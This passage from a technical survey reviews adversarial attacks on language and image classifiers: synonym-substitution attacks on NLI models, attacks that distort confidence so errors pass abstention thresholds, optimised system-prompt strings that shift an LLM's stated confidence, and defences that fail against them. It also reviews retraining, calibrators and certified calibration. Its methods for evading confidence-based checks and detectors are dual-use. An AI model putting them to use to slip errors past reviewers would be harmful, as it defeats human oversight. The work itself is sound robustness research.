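| Correct answer pushed below the threshold | entailment | 0.70 | The system abstains, and a reviewer's time is wasted |
| Unchanged answer with distorted confidence | entailment | 0.99 | The system gives the right answer with too much certainty |

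Most attack studies report the attack success rate, the share of correctly answered inputs for which the search finds an edit that changes the answer. This rate includes both confident and low-confidence errors, so it overstates how many of these errors would pass a confidence threshold. It also leaves out the last two outcomes.

Distorted confidence does the most harm when the original answer is wrong. If the model wrongly answered "neutral" with a confidence of 0.60, the system would abstain. An edit that raises the confidence to 0.95 makes the system return the wrong answer. The model's overall accuracy stays the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the change.

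### Synonym attacks on NLI

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known early attack on NLI models. TextFooler needs the model's score for each label but no knowledge of the model's internals. It estimates which words matter most to the answer, then replaces them with synonyms one at a time until the answer changes. Each synonym must have the same part of speech as the word it replaces, and an automatic measure must rate the new sentence as similar to the old one.

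BERT classified 89.4% of a sample of SNLI pairs correctly before the attack and less than 15% after it. Jin and colleagues obtained similar results on MNLI and with two older kinds of model. The number of queries depends mainly on the length of the text. Against BERT, the attack needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. Limiting how often a user of a service can submit near-identical inputs would therefore make the attack harder.

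The evaluation measured accuracy, the share of words changed, similarity and the number of queries, but not the confidence of the wrong answers, so it can't show how many of these errors a confidence threshold would have caught.

### Edits that change the correct label

Synonym replacement is risky in NLI because small differences in meaning can change the correct label. For example, "A dog is running on the beach" entails "A dog is outside". If an attack replaces "dog" with "puppy" in the second sentence, the correct label becomes neutral. A model that changes its answer to "neutral" is right, but the change is still counted as a successful attack.

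Invalid edits probably inflate the number of confident errors in particular. When an edit changes the true label, a good model should be confident in its new answer, so the evaluation counts a correct response as a confident error, the worst of the four outcomes.

Jin and colleagues checked for this by asking two native speakers to label a mix of original and edited sentences from 100 SNLI test items. They concluded that people still classified the edited sentences correctly. A larger check by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, gave a much less favourable result. They applied TextFooler and other automated attacks to several language tasks, including 1,000 development examples each from MNLI and QQP. They attacked BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models, kept an edit only if it fooled all three, and discarded word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words.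 Five people then labelled each remaining example, and the researchers included it in the benchmark, AdvGLUE, only if at least four agreed on the original label.

| | MNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate before filtering | 65.5% | 42.3% |
| Average attack success rate after filtering | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Share of successful edits removed | 93.4% | 96.1% |
| Agreement between annotators before filtering (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.33 | 0.30 |
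| Agreement between annotators after filtering | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Fleiss' kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The low values before filtering mean that many of the edited pairs had no clear label.

In *Adversarial GLUE*, automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the edits, those that failed to fool all three targets or changed too many words. Of the edits that reached the annotators, 30% to 40% were removed because too few annotators agreed on a label, and another 20% to 30% because most chose a different label from the original. This breakdown does not support the paper's abstract, which attributes the removal of around 90% of the edits to changed meanings or misled annotators.

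Between 30% and 50% of the edits that people checked were valid. If the same share of the edits that the automatic filters removed were valid, attacks would succeed with valid edits on roughly 20% to 33% of the MNLI pairs. That is much lower than the raw rate of 65.5% but much higher than the filtered rate of 3.8%, which also excludes valid edits that fooled only one or two of the targets.

The filters removed 97.6% of the successful MNLI edits made by TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, compared with 87.1% for TextBugger, which introduces typos. Typos usually preserve the meaning because people can tell which word was intended. The final benchmark still contains doubtful cases. In one QQP pair, an attack replaced "influenced" with "infected" in a question about people who have influenced your life, but the official label is still "duplicate".

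Models did badly on the filtered examples. DeBERTa-large did best on the MNLI part, with 58% and 52% accuracy on its two halves. ELECTRA-large got only 15% and 20%, well below the 33% expected from guessing, although it had the highest average score of the tested models on the ordinary GLUE tasks. ELECTRA was not one of the three targets, so it must share some of their weaknesses. On QQP, BERT-large scored 38% and T5-large 63%.

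These scores reflect more than automated attacks, because about 41% of the 1,864 MNLI test pairs come from other sources, such as ANLI and the stress tests. AdvGLUE is also a fixed test set, so a newer model's score on it is not the worst case for that model. Wang and colleagues scored only the answers, so the results don't show whether abstention would help. Several models are below 50% accuracy. At that level, a stricter threshold should not improve accuracy if the assumptions about the margins in the theorem of Jones and colleagues hold.

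### Where the search stops

TextFooler stops as soon as the answer changes. If several replacements would change it, the program picks the one closest in meaning to the original, whatever the model's confidence. If confidence changed smoothly from edit to edit, the search would always end near the decision boundary, where the two most probable labels are tied. MaxProb cannot exceed 0.5 at a tie, so a threshold of 0.9 would catch all of these errors. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) similarly point out in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* that an image that has only just crossed the boundary may have very high uncertainty.

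It would be a mistake to conclude that abstention defeats the attack, because an attacker who knows about the threshold can keep going. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, give an example in which the language model Llama-3-8B judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The search continues after the answer has changed:

| Words replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
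|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the wrong label | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The second replacement changes the answer to a wrong label with a score of 0.78. A threshold of 0.9 would reject that answer, but one more replacement raises its score to 0.94. An evaluation that stopped at the first wrong answer would have recorded only the error that this threshold rejects. The score combines up to 20 guesses by the model with its stated confidence in each, so it is not MaxProb. Formento and colleagues report the same pattern in multiple examples but don't give a rate.

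The correct label in this example is doubtful after the edits. The original sentence praises the film as a "refreshingly serious look", but the first replacement turns "refreshingly" into "blithely". This removes most of the praise, so a reader might no longer call the sentence positive. A longer search can raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer, but it also makes more edits, and each edit could change the correct label. Measuring what abstention catches would require continuing each search until the wrong answer passed the threshold, then having people check the result.

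AdvGLUE may contain fewer errors near the boundary than the raw output of the attacks, because an edit that barely changes one model's answer is less likely to fool two others. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) asked language models to state their confidence on film-review sentences and on the AdvGLUE versions of those sentences. Accuracy fell on the AdvGLUE versions, but average confidence fell by at most 5%.

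This suggests that many of the new errors were confident, but we can't be sure from an average. If a fifth of the answers became wrong and accounted for the whole 5-point drop, their confidence would have fallen by 25 points on average, enough for a threshold to catch many of them. Reporting confidence separately for right and wrong answers would show how confident the errors were.

### Attacks that change confidence but not the answer

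An attacker can also leave every answer unchanged and damage only the confidence ranking. Galil and El-Yaniv's method adds faint noise to an image to lower the model's confidence when its answer is right and raise it when the answer is wrong. If the noise would change the answer, the method halves the noise's strength and tries again, so accuracy stays the same.

The attack was tested on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset. EfficientNet-B0, which classifies 77.7% of them correctly, had an AURC of 0.069 before the attack. An attacker with full knowledge of the model could raise AURC to 0.553 by changing each pixel by at most 0.5% of the brightness range. The worst possible value at this accuracy is 0.558, so the attack almost completely reversed the confidence ranking. Nearly all of the 20% most confident answers were wrong.

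Attackers who could see only the model's answers had to design the noise on ten other networks and rely on it working against the target model too. With ten times as much noise allowed, this raised EfficientNet's AURC to 0.301, which is worse than the 0.223 expected from a random ranking. Averaging over five networks helped somewhat. Under the same kind of attack, AURC reached 0.457 for a single ResNet50 network and 0.381 for a group of five. When the attacker's own networks had different designs from the group's, the group's AURC was 0.291, still worse than random.

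SelectiveNet, a network trained to decide when to abstain, did no better. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked two versions of it on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with full knowledge of each. At a coverage of 78%, the selective risk of one version rose from 0.67% to 8.29%. Its error rate on all inputs was 6.46%, so its risk at that coverage could not exceed 8.30%, which means practically every error passed the threshold.

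The attacker has to know which answers are wrong, which is a serious obstacle in practice, though a more accurate model could supply the correct labels. Some attackers would not need them. For example, someone trying to harm a lender could raise confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) studied four versions of this idea, again without changing the answer. An underconfidence attack lowers every confidence score, and an overconfidence attack raises every score. A maximum miscalibration attack lowers the scores of right answers and raises those of wrong ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv did. A random attack moves each score towards a random target. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 network with an accuracy of 88.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attacker could query the network but not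 inspect it.

| Attack | Mean confidence | ECE | Mean number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 74 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 16 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 73 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 69 |

The overconfidence attack is among the most dangerous for a system that acts on confident answers, even though it produces the lowest ECE. With a mean confidence of 0.996, at least 96% of the answers must be above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 rejects almost nothing, and between 8% and 12% of the accepted answers are wrong. The underconfidence attack produces a far higher ECE, but it mainly makes the system abstain on inputs it would have got right, which overloads reviewers without letting more errors through.

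Raising confidence is harder than lowering it by the same amount. For images with a confidence near 90%, lowering it by about ten points took 9 queries on average, and raising it by as much took 37. For a vision transformer, the figures were 20 and 884. The overconfidence attack needs few queries in the table only because most of the original scores were already close to 1.

These attacks are also harder to detect than attacks that change the answer. One detector was 98% accurate at recognising ordinary attacks on the CIFAR-100 network. Its accuracy fell to 65.5% for underconfidence attacks and 50.5% for overconfidence attacks, the latter about the same as guessing.

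### What carries over to text

The basic strategy carries over to text, because any search with access to a confidence score can also try to raise or lower it. A program like TextFooler would need only a different goal and stopping rule. An obvious way to change the score is to exploit the model's shortcuts. If a duplicate detector relies on word overlap, rewriting one question to reuse more of the other's words should make "duplicate" more probable, whether or not the two questions mean the same thing.

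Attacks on text probably can't be as precise as the image attacks. A program can gradually weaken pixel noise until the answer stays the same, but it can't make a word replacement gradually. In the film-review example, a single replacement moved the score from 0.33 to 0.78. Such jumps make it difficult to adjust confidence without also changing the answer. A new word may also change the correct label, whereas faint noise leaves a picture's content intact, so an attack on text would need more checking by people. The near-total reversal on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to what would happen on SNLI or QQP.

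### Attacks on stated confidence

Many commercial language models do not reveal their internal probabilities, so users have to ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. Obadinma and Zhu tried to lower these stated scores. They used 200 medical exam questions, 200 questions that invite common misconceptions, and 200 yes-or-no questions that require several facts. They ran most tests on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, and fewer on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. They obtained confidence scores in four ways, including asking for a score with the answer, asking for one after step-by-step reasoning, and averaging scores over several attempts.

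Some attacks edited the question. Others added a short string of words to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. A search optimised this string once, and the attacker could then reuse it for any question. For comparison, Obadinma and Zhu added random words related to confidence.

| Attack | Model | Fall in mean confidence (points) | Originally correct answers that changed |
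|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the question | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 5.8 | 22% |
| Words replaced, swapped or removed in the question | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 | 42% |
| Optimised words in the system prompt | Llama-3-8B | 10.3 | 56% |
| Optimised words in the system prompt | GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 7% |
| Random words in the system prompt | Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 45% |
| Random words in the system prompt | GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 6% |

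The largest fall in any setting was 29.5 points. The two larger models were not clearly safer, with average falls of 4 to 7 points when the attacks edited the question.

For abstention, the changed answers matter more than the fall in confidence. Random words changed 45% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers, while its mean confidence hardly changed. Similarly, when Obadinma and Zhu deleted the most important words of a question one by one, the answers changed increasingly often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of the question was gone. Confidence that changes so little when most of the question is missing offers little basis for abstaining.

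The biggest changes in confidence occurred where the answer also changed, so a threshold might catch some of the new errors. Removing or swapping words can also change a question's meaning, so a different answer may be correct. None of the three question sets tests NLI or duplicate detection.

All of these attacks were designed to lower confidence, so their direct effect is to cause needless abstentions. Obadinma and Zhu think attacks could also raise confidence, but they expect those attacks to have less effect because the models are already so confident. For example, GPT-3.5 usually stated a confidence above 90% when asked directly, so a system that abstains below 90% would accept most of its answers even without an attack.

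Stated confidence can also help an attacker change the answer. When Formento and colleagues used it to guide their search on Llama-3-8B, the success rate on yes-or-no questions was 46%, compared with 30% for the best attack that saw only the answers. This implies that a service is easier to attack if it shows users its confidence scores.

Obadinma and Zhu tested four defences on Llama-3-8B against a version of the optimised string that reads more like natural language. Rewording the prompt before passing it to the model did little to reduce the attack's effect. SmoothLLM, which makes small random changes to copies of the prompt and combines the results, was similarly ineffective. Both defences also changed the stated confidence on harmless prompts, in 72% to 100% of cases for SmoothLLM. The other two defences, a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability and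 a screening tool called LLM-Guard, try to block suspicious prompts. In most settings, each let through more than half of the prompts on which the attack had lowered confidence.

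## Intervention studies: what has been tried to restore useful confidence

Researchers have tried to make confidence useful again by changing how the model learns or by computing a better confidence score without changing the model. Training on adversarial pairs has had by far the largest effect on PAWS and HANS, but it helps much less with patterns the added pairs do not cover. Most of the new confidence scores beat MaxProb on ordinary data, but hardly anyone has tested them on adversarial pairs.

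### Adding PAWS pairs to the training data

When Zhang and colleagues added the PAWS-QQP training pairs to QQP, BERT's accuracy on PAWS-QQP rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, and its accuracy on QQP did not fall. Labelling took the most effort. Each pair needed five judgments of about 24 seconds each, so the 11,988 training pairs alone took roughly 400 hours.

Confidence probably became more useful as well. The area under BERT's precision-recall curve rose from 35.1%, barely better than a random ranking, to 83.1%. This evidence is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure selective risk or calibration. But even if the retrained model abstained at random, its AURC would be only 0.15, compared with about 0.67 for random abstention before retraining.

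Extra pairs help only if the model can represent word order. A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, went from 29% to 30%. DIIN, a network with 590,000 parameters (BERT has over 100 million), went from 33% to 84%. With half of the PAWS-QQP training pairs, BERT and DIIN both reached an area under the precision-recall curve of about 74%, and both were still improving when all the pairs had been used.

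BERT and DIIN also make different mistakes after training on PAWS, so a system could instead abstain whenever they disagree. On the 8,000 test pairs of PAWS-Wiki, DIIN was right on 280 of the 687 pairs that BERT got wrong, and the system would avoid those 280 errors. DIIN's overall accuracy was between 89% and 92%, depending on its training, so the system would still answer at least 90% of the pairs. Its error rate on the pairs it answered would be about 5.5%, compared with BERT's 8.6% on all pairs. Averaging models does not help when they share a shortcut, as the theory section explained, but these two no longer seem to share one.

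### How far the gains carry over

PAWS-QQP and PAWS-Wiki contain the same kind of word swap in different kinds of text. The table shows DIIN's area under the precision-recall curve on each. A random ranking would score 31% on PAWS-QQP and 44% on PAWS-Wiki.

| Training data | PAWS-QQP | PAWS-Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| QQP | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| QQP and PAWS-QQP | 77.8% | 70.5% |
| QQP and PAWS-Wiki | 58.5% | 92.9% |
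| QQP and both | 87.0% | 93.4% |

Training on swapped Quora questions improves results on Wikipedia sentences about half as much as training on Wikipedia sentences does, and the reverse is also true. This is good transfer across topic and style, but the same program swapped words in both sets. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) describes a different problem, paraphrases that share as few words as possible. PAWS has no such pairs, so there is little reason to expect training on it to help with them.

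HANS allows a stricter test, because its 30 templates differ in grammar. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the templates and added them to MNLI. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. To find out whether BERT had merely memorised the templates, they trained it five more times, each time leaving out six templates and testing on those six. Averaging their results over all 30 templates gives these accuracies:

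| Templates | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and the other HANS templates |
|---|---|---|
| 15 with non-entailed pairs | 12% | 56% |
| 15 with entailed pairs | 98% | 73% |
| All 30 | 55% | 64% |

With the added training data, BERT got much better at rejecting false entailments, but it also began to reject true ones, so overall accuracy rose by only nine points. Accuracy went from 0% to 100% on pairs that swap subject and object. It fell from 100% to 0% on the template in which "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", so the error rate there is 100% at every confidence threshold. The training data contained passive sentences with non-entailed hypotheses, and McCoy and colleagues think BERT may have learned that a passive premise always means non-entailment, which would mean the added data replaced one shortcut with another.

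Training on HANS-like data improved BERT's accuracy on an outside set of comparative sentences, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", even though HANS has no comparatives. The improvement was large on the short sentences and modest on the long ones.

Results on ANLI are less encouraging. Training RoBERTa on the first round's pairs and FEVER helped it on that round but not on the third, whose writers were looking for the weaknesses that remained, as a persistent attacker would.

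### Lowering confidence where a shortcut works

If developers know the shortcut but have no adversarial pairs, they can teach the model to be less confident whenever the shortcut would have been enough. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych do this in *Mind the Trade-off*. They train a small model that sees only overlap features, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. For each training pair, β is the probability that this small model gives to the correct label. They also train an ordinary BERT model and use its probabilities p_j, after flattening them, as targets for a second BERT:

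target_j = p_j^(1 − β) / (p_1^(1 − β) + … + p_K^(1 − β))

Suppose the first BERT gives "duplicate" a probability of 0.95. The target is 0.93 when overlap alone gives little indication of the answer (β = 0.1), but falls to 0.64 when overlap nearly determines it (β = 0.8). Label smoothing, by contrast, lowers the target by the same amount for every pair.

On MNLI, accuracy stayed at 84.3% and ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.054. Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%. Utama and colleagues also plotted confidence on the non-entailed subsequence pairs of HANS. The new model was less confident on these pairs, and its remaining confident answers were more often right. This is rare direct evidence of more useful confidence on an adversarial set. However, the team didn't report ECE or AURC for HANS, and they had designed the overlap features with HANS in mind.

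The method helped much less with duplicate detection. Accuracy on PAWS rose from 9.8% to 19.8% for non-duplicates but fell from 96.9% to 91.0% for duplicates. Assuming the usual share of duplicates in PAWS-QQP, overall accuracy rose from about 37% to 42%. The shortcut works too well on QQP. The small model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of QQP's training pairs, compared with 12% of MNLI's, so more than half of the targets become nearly flat and the second BERT has little to learn from. When Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data, ordinary BERT reached 71.6% on the remaining PAWS pairs and the new method reached 77.1%, so most of the improvement came from the extra pairs.

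Better accuracy on adversarial pairs does not guarantee better calibration. Learned-mixin, which reduces the weight of training pairs that a shortcut can solve, raised accuracy on HANS to 64.9%, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) on MNLI from 0.090 to 0.099.

Removing one shortcut does not necessarily help with other difficulties. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) took models trained to resist the overlap shortcut and tested them on several other NLI datasets. They improved on SICK and SciTail but lost 0.6 points on the GLUE diagnostic set, one of the four adversarial NLI sets in the 17-dataset comparison.

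### A calibrator that learns from difficulty

The calibrators in the 17-dataset comparison mostly failed on adversarial data. In *Towards Improving Selective Prediction Ability of NLP Systems*, Varshney and colleagues tried a more elaborate calibrator, based on the idea that a model is more likely to be wrong on inputs it was slow to learn.

The classifier labels a held-out set after each of its three passes through the training data. For each held-out input, s is the average probability it gave to the correct label, and 1 − s is the difficulty score. A random forest then learns to predict this target:

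target = 0.5 + max(s, MaxProb)/2 if the final answer is right

target = 0.5 − min(s, MaxProb)/2 if the final answer is wrong

The forest uses MaxProb, the predicted label, the sentence lengths, a measure of similarity in meaning, the number of shared words, and whether the sentences contain negation words or numbers. Its prediction serves as the confidence score, so new inputs need neither a difficulty score nor a correct label.

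Oddly, this target trains the forest to give confident errors more confidence than hesitant ones. A confident error with a MaxProb of 0.95 and an s of 0.06 gets a target of 0.47, while a hesitant one with a MaxProb of 0.55 and an s of 0.40 gets 0.30. The simpler regression forest in the 17-dataset comparison has the opposite order, with targets of 0.03 and 0.23. Varshney and colleagues found that the new target worked better on their data, but the older target looks safer for adversarial inputs, where confident errors cause the harm.

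The results for BERT were as follows, with AURC multiplied by 100:

| Training data | Test data | AURC of MaxProb | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 2.78 | 15.81% |
| SNLI | MNLI | 14.22 | 2.19% |
| SNLI | NLI Stress Test | 31.57 | 5.64% |
| MRPC | MRPC | 6.13 | 6.19% |
| MRPC | QQP | 40.46 | 13.9% |

Varshney and colleagues measure the improvement relative to the lowest AURC any ranking could reach, so the AURC itself fell by a smaller percentage. On QQP, it fell by at most 5.6 points, which would still leave it at about 35.

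The paper's abstract presents the 5.64% improvement as the out-of-domain result for NLI, but it comes from the Stress Test alone, which the researchers elsewhere class as adversarial, so it is some evidence about adversarial inputs. The improvement was 8.0% on antonyms and numbers, 6.6% on pairs with added phrases such as "and true is true", and 0.2% on spelling errors. The forest was not trained on these pairs, but its inputs include shared words, negation words and numbers, which are among the things the Stress Test manipulates. MaxProb's AURC on antonyms and numbers was 47.9, so even with an 8% improvement the system is wrong nearly as often as before.

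The paper reports no results on HANS, ANLI or PAWS. Like the earlier calibrators, the forest was trained only on in-domain pairs, so its overlap feature could easily raise its confidence on a PAWS pair.

### A calibrator that sees data from another source

In-domain data contain few examples of the errors a model will make elsewhere, so Kamath and colleagues also trained their calibrator on data from a second source. The calibrator was a random forest that used the passage length, the answer length and the five highest probabilities from a BERT model trained on the question-answering dataset SQuAD. Its training data were 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from another dataset. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from a third dataset, which neither the BERT model nor the forest had seen. The table averages results over 20 such combinations of datasets.

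| Confidence score | AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0.205 | 48% | 21% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 0.193 | 54% | 27% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 0.185 | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ranking | 0.096 | 75% | 67% |

The calibrator closes about a fifth of the gap between MaxProb and a perfect ranking, and more than half of that improvement comes from the SQuAD data alone. Unlike the difficulty-score method, it was tested only on question answering, and none of the datasets was adversarial.

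The calibrator outperforms MaxProb mainly because it can tell sources apart. At a MaxProb of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% on the other datasets, so the same threshold corresponded to different accuracy on each. Passage length helps the calibrator correct for this because it tends to differ between sources. When all the test questions came from one source, the calibrator was hardly better than MaxProb. It helped most when the second and third datasets were similar, for instance when both used snippets of web pages.

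A calibrator for duplicate detection could use PAWS pairs as its second source of training data. Question length would help little, because scrambling a question doesn't change its length. Word overlap would help more, and the calibrator would probably learn to assign lower confidence to "duplicate" predictions whenever two questions have the same words. This would prevent many errors on PAWS, but it would also send reviewers many ordinary pairs that the model gets right, since most QQP pairs with identical words are duplicates.

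If such pairs are available, training the model on them may work better than using them to train a calibrator. Kamath and colleagues compared the two options for question answering. When the examples came from the same source as the test questions, retraining the model gave a lower (better) AURC than training a calibrator, 0.164 compared with 0.179. When they came from a different source, the calibrator did better, at 0.185 compared with 0.196. A calibrator therefore makes most sense when developers expect unfamiliar inputs but don't know what they will look like.

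### Confidence from behaviour under distraction

*CaliDist*, a 2026 paper by Jawad and Caragea, introduces a score based on how easily misleading hints sway a language model. The model first answers normally. It then answers again once for each label it did not choose, with a distractor that favours that label. For NLI, this means three runs in total. Jawad and Caragea tested three kinds of distractor:

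- an assertion, such as "My teacher tells me the answer is" followed by the wrong label
- a question, such as "Do you think the answer could be" followed by the wrong label
- a corrupted input, such as a hypothesis with the added sentence "This sentence contradicts the premise"

Two quantities summarise the reaction. Prediction instability, μ, adds up the model's confidence in every distracted answer that differs from the original one, and divides by the number of distractors. Confidence instability, δ, is the absolute difference between the original confidence p and the average confidence under distraction. They combine into a reliability score and a new confidence:

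λ = (1 − μ) / δ

new confidence = p / (1 + exp(−b(λ − a)))

A tiny constant prevents division by zero, and the method rescales λ to run from 0 to 10. The rescaling and the constants a and b come from 200 labelled examples of the task. The fraction multiplying p is always below 1, so the method can only lower confidence.

The paper illustrates this with a = 2 and b = 1, without rescaling λ, for a model that starts with a confidence of 0.9. If the model changes its answer for nearly every distractor (μ = 0.95) and its average confidence is then 0.95, λ is 1 and the adjusted confidence is 0.24. If it mostly keeps its answer (μ = 0.1) but its average confidence drops to 0.4, λ is 1.8 and the adjusted confidence is 0.41. If neither the answer nor the average confidence changes much, the adjusted confidence stays close to 0.9.

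The next table gives results for two open models on MNLI, MSciNLI (sentence pairs from scientific papers) and paraphrases from Twitter. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Ranges cover the three kinds of distractor.

| Model | Dataset | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
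|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MNLI | 0.028 | 0.027–0.028 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MSciNLI | 0.258 | 0.050–0.062 | 0.283 | 0.216–0.219 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Twitter | 0.135 | 0.038–0.070 | 0.209 | 0.187–0.192 |
| Qwen3-8B | MNLI | 0.294 | 0.064–0.110 | 0.299 | 0.214–0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B | MSciNLI | 0.386 | 0.021–0.065 | 0.386 | 0.226–0.234 |
| Qwen3-8B | Twitter | 0.395 | 0.024–0.059 | 0.397 | 0.214–0.247 |

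ECE falls sharply except for Llama on MNLI, where it was already low. But most of Qwen's improvement seems to come from lowering its confidence on all answers. Its original Brier scores are almost equal to its ECEs, which happens when a model is nearly 100% confident in everything. Its accuracy must then be about 70% on MNLI and about 61% on the other two datasets. Giving every answer in a dataset a confidence equal to the accuracy on that dataset would produce an ECE of zero and Brier scores of about 0.21, 0.24 and 0.24. The method's Brier scores are hardly better than that, and a constant confidence can't be used to decide which questions to abstain on.

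The paper also reports that Qwen's AUROC, which measures how often a right answer ranks above a wrong one, rose from 0.638 to 0.683 on MSciNLI and from 0.541 to 0.640 on the Twitter pairs. The method therefore improved ranking, which temperature scaling did not do on HANS, but by far less than one would expect from the ECEs. With stated confidence from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, it made little difference even to ECE.

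### Shortcut errors under distraction

Jawad and Caragea did not test their score on HANS, ANLI or PAWS. It would work there only if wrong answers based on shortcuts are easier to change than right ones, and there are reasons to doubt that they are.

Adding an assertion or a question as a distractor leaves both original sentences unchanged, so the overlap that misled the model remains. Suppose a duplicate detector gives "duplicate" a logit 3 above "not a duplicate" because the two questions share all their words, and a distractor reduces this gap by 1. Confidence then falls from 0.95 to 0.88 whether "duplicate" is right or wrong. The reliability score is therefore the same in both cases, and a very confident error gets a high score.

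Corrupting the hypothesis might work better. The added sentence contains words that are not in the premise, so it weakens the overlap, as "and true is true" did in the Stress Test. An answer based on overlap might then change while one based on meaning does not. This difference would help if the model relied on overlap for its wrong answers and on meaning for its right ones. But a model like the BERT of 2019 relied on overlap for both, so its correct "entailment" answers on HANS would be just as unstable as its errors.

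Comparing the reliability scores of a model's correct and incorrect "entailment" answers on HANS would take little work. Delaunay's small decision models would be good candidates because they still give many incorrect ones.

### Certified calibration

The evidence for all the repairs so far comes from tests, and a new attack could overturn those results. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates how bad calibration can become under any sufficiently small change to an image.

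Changing each pixel by less than 1% of the brightness range, without changing any of the classifier's answers, raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of an ImageNet classifier from 0.037 to 0.472. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses altered images with their correct labels, made the attacks much less effective. The same attacks raised the ECE of a classifier trained this way from 0.090 to at most 0.135. However, this training worsened calibration on unaltered images.

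The certificates rely on smoothing, in which the system classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and combines the results. Known theorems then give a radius within which the answer cannot change, and lower and upper limits on the confidence. The radius is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Because the answers are fixed within this radius, the Brier score is worst when every right answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer its highest.

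certified Brier score = (sum of (1 − l)² over right answers + sum of u² over wrong answers) / N

If a model gives one right answer with a confidence of 0.90 and one wrong answer with a confidence of 0.60, and an attack can only move the first confidence between 0.70 and 0.97 and the second between 0.40 and 0.80, the Brier score is 0.185 without an attack and at most 0.365 with one. The worst ECE is harder to find because changing an answer's confidence can also move it to another bin. Emde and colleagues search for it numerically, but the search might miss a worse case, so the result is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

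The same limits could show which wrong answers an attack cannot push above an abstention threshold. In the example, the wrong answer's upper limit is 0.80, so no permitted change can raise its confidence above a threshold of 0.9. Emde and colleagues do not calculate selective risk, but its worst case could be calculated from the number of wrong answers with u above the threshold and the number of right answers with l above it.

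Adversarial calibration training continues a network's training on images altered to make its calibration as bad as possible. On CIFAR-10, the estimated worst-case ECE fell from 0.109 to 0.100 for changes of up to 0.05, and from 0.564 to 0.471 for changes of up to 1.0, which is still far too high to rely on. On ImageNet the gains were only one or two percentage points. Training this way takes about 3% longer than ordinary adversarial training. The certificates take a lot of computation, since the experiments used 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

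Word substitutions are harder to cover for several reasons:

- There is no small step from one word to the next. A language model represents words as lists of numbers, but a slightly altered list usually corresponds to no word at all, and two synonyms can be far apart. A radius in these numbers would therefore say little about which sentences it covers.
- A certificate would need a list of permitted replacements, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If each of ten words has five alternatives, there are about 60 million versions of the sentence.
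- Every permitted version must keep the original label, which synonym attacks on NLI often fail to do.

A perfect certificate for synonyms would guarantee that a model's confidence stays about the same when someone replaces words with synonyms, but it would not solve the problem that PAWS and HANS expose. If a model is 95% confident that "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse" are duplicates, its answer is wrong before anyone has attacked it, and the certificate would only keep its confidence in that answer high.

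### Comparison of the interventions

"Extra computation" in the table refers to the work beyond training and running the original model once.

| Intervention | Extra data | Extra computation | In-domain result | Adversarial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS pairs in training | 11,988 labelled pairs | Slightly longer training | QQP accuracy unchanged at 90.5% | PAWS-QQP accuracy from 33.5% to 85.0%; about half of the gain carries over between Quora and Wikipedia |
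| HANS-like pairs in training | 30,000 generated pairs | Slightly longer training | MNLI accuracy from 84.1% to 84.4% | Accuracy on withheld templates from 55% to 64% |
| Lower confidence where overlap is enough | None, but the shortcut must be known | Training a small model and a second BERT | MNLI ECE from 0.090 to 0.054 | HANS accuracy from 61% to 69%, with the method aimed at HANS; PAWS from about 37% to 42% |
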